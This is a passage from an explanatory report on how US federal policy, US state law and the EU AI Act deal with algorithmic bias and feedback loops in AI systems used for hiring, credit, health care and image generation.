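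President Trump turned this objection into policy on 23 July 2025 with the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and it lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" among the things it opposes. On 11 December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order, giving them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Agencies must write the two principles into contracts and ask vendors for documents about how a model works and how users can report problems. Vendors can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing material such as a model's standing instructions, so in practice the order relies a good deal on transparency. The order covers what the government buys, but it could also affect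 the models other customers use, because a developer may not want to maintain a separate model for one customer.

The objection is strongest where a correction makes output false, but it is a weaker argument for leaving models alone, because an uncorrected model isn't neutral either. Stable Diffusion showed women as a far smaller share of scientists than they really are, so moving its pictures towards the real share would make them more accurate. The order also classes unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideological concepts, but researchers can measure whether a particular hiring system treats equally qualified applicants differently.

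People who hold these different views might accept some of the same repairs. Ranking patients by illness instead of cost makes the software better at its stated purpose, and people can support that change without deciding how many patients of each race should get a nurse. It is harder to agree on how many women should appear in pictures of chief executives, because the answer depends on whether the goal is accuracy, equality or redress for past exclusion, and that goal can't be settled by measurement.

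### The European Union's clause on feedback loops

Unusually, the EU's AI Act addresses feedback loops directly. Under Article 15(4), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also address any loops that remain. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and public benefits.

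The clause does not cover a bank that uses a fixed model and replaces it every January with one trained on the past year's loans, even though the loop is the same. Article 10 partly covers this case by requiring developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", and to identify relevant gaps in the data. Neither article covers a general chatbot whose stories end up in another model's training data, unless someone puts the chatbot to a high-risk use. The Act's entries on policing mostly concern assessments of individuals, so they may not cover a map that predicts burglaries street by street.

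Article 14 requires that the people overseeing these systems be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output. The hiring and tissue-sample experiments suggest that awareness alone won't stop them from relying on it too much.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed them.

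| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and education | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market by then can stay there without meeting the new requirements as long as its design doesn't change significantly. It is unclear whether the systems covered by Article 15(4), which alter themselves by learning from new records, change their design when they do so.

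The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by then, on quality management. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were mostly cosmetic and gave Brussels more time.

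One of the 2026 changes could help detect bias. Europe's privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health, which makes it hard to check how a system treats different groups. A new Article 4a lets developers and users of any AI system process such data when strictly necessary to find and correct serious bias. It does not require them to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk. Age is not on the list of sensitive data, so companies did not need this exception to test for age bias.

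### The United States

The long-standing American legal doctrine of disparate impact is well suited to breaking the cycle because it doesn't require intent, and most of the loops described here can occur without it. Under the doctrine, a policy that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group is lawful only if it serves a legitimate need that no less discriminatory alternative would meet. On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the doctrine as far as possible, and they have since done so for jobs, credit and care.

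Dorsey & Whitney's *Disparate Impact Liability* (2025) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) told its investigators on 15 September 2025 to close all pending charges based on disparate impact. In June 2026, the Justice Department declared that liability for disparate impact alone is unconstitutional. HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) summarises the department's argument that fear of such claims will pressure employers to consider race, and that unequal results should count only as evidence of intentional discrimination.

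The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the disparate impact doctrine from its main fair-lending rule, effective 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The health department has also dropped it from its rules on race discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. A hospital that ranked patients by cost, without considering race, would therefore have less to fear from federal officials than before.

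The Federal Trade Commission has also given up enforcing the disparate-impact doctrine. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* reports that the agency calls disparate-impact analysis "virtually limitless" because almost any neutral policy affects groups differently. Unequal results are easy to find, but liability under the doctrine also depends on whether the policy is necessary. The Justice Department's worry about race-conscious decisions has little force when the better alternative, such as predicting illness, does not use race.

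Agencies can't repeal a statute by choosing not to enforce it, and Baker Donelson's *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind* notes that courts have the final say. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so workers can still sue. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software screens job applicants, for age discrimination, and in May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed as a collective action open to other applicants aged 40 and over. In housing, the doctrine rests on a 2015 Supreme Court decision. Consumer Finance Monitor points out that this decision would remain binding even if the housing department withdrew its own rules. A mortgage lender could therefore escape a claim under credit law but still face the same claim under housing law.

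States have moved the other way. Since 1 October 2025 California's employment rules have explicitly covered automated systems that discriminate, including by effect, and employers must keep the relevant records for four years. Since 1 January 2026 an Illinois law has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for a protected group. Both states protect workers aged 40 and over. In 2024 Colorado passed a broader law requiring reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination" in areas such as jobs, loans and health care, but in August 2025 its legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026. In a further order in December 2025, President Trump complained that the Colorado law might force AI models to produce false results, and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

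From 1 January 2027, businesses covered by California's privacy law will have to tell people before using automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. They must also explain on request how it works, and let people opt out or, in many cases, appeal to a human. These rules apply only if the technology replaces human judgement or comes close to it. A company can avoid them by having a recruiter review the system's output, provided the recruiter understands it and has the authority to overrule it. In the hiring experiment, participants had that authority but followed the recommendations almost exactly.
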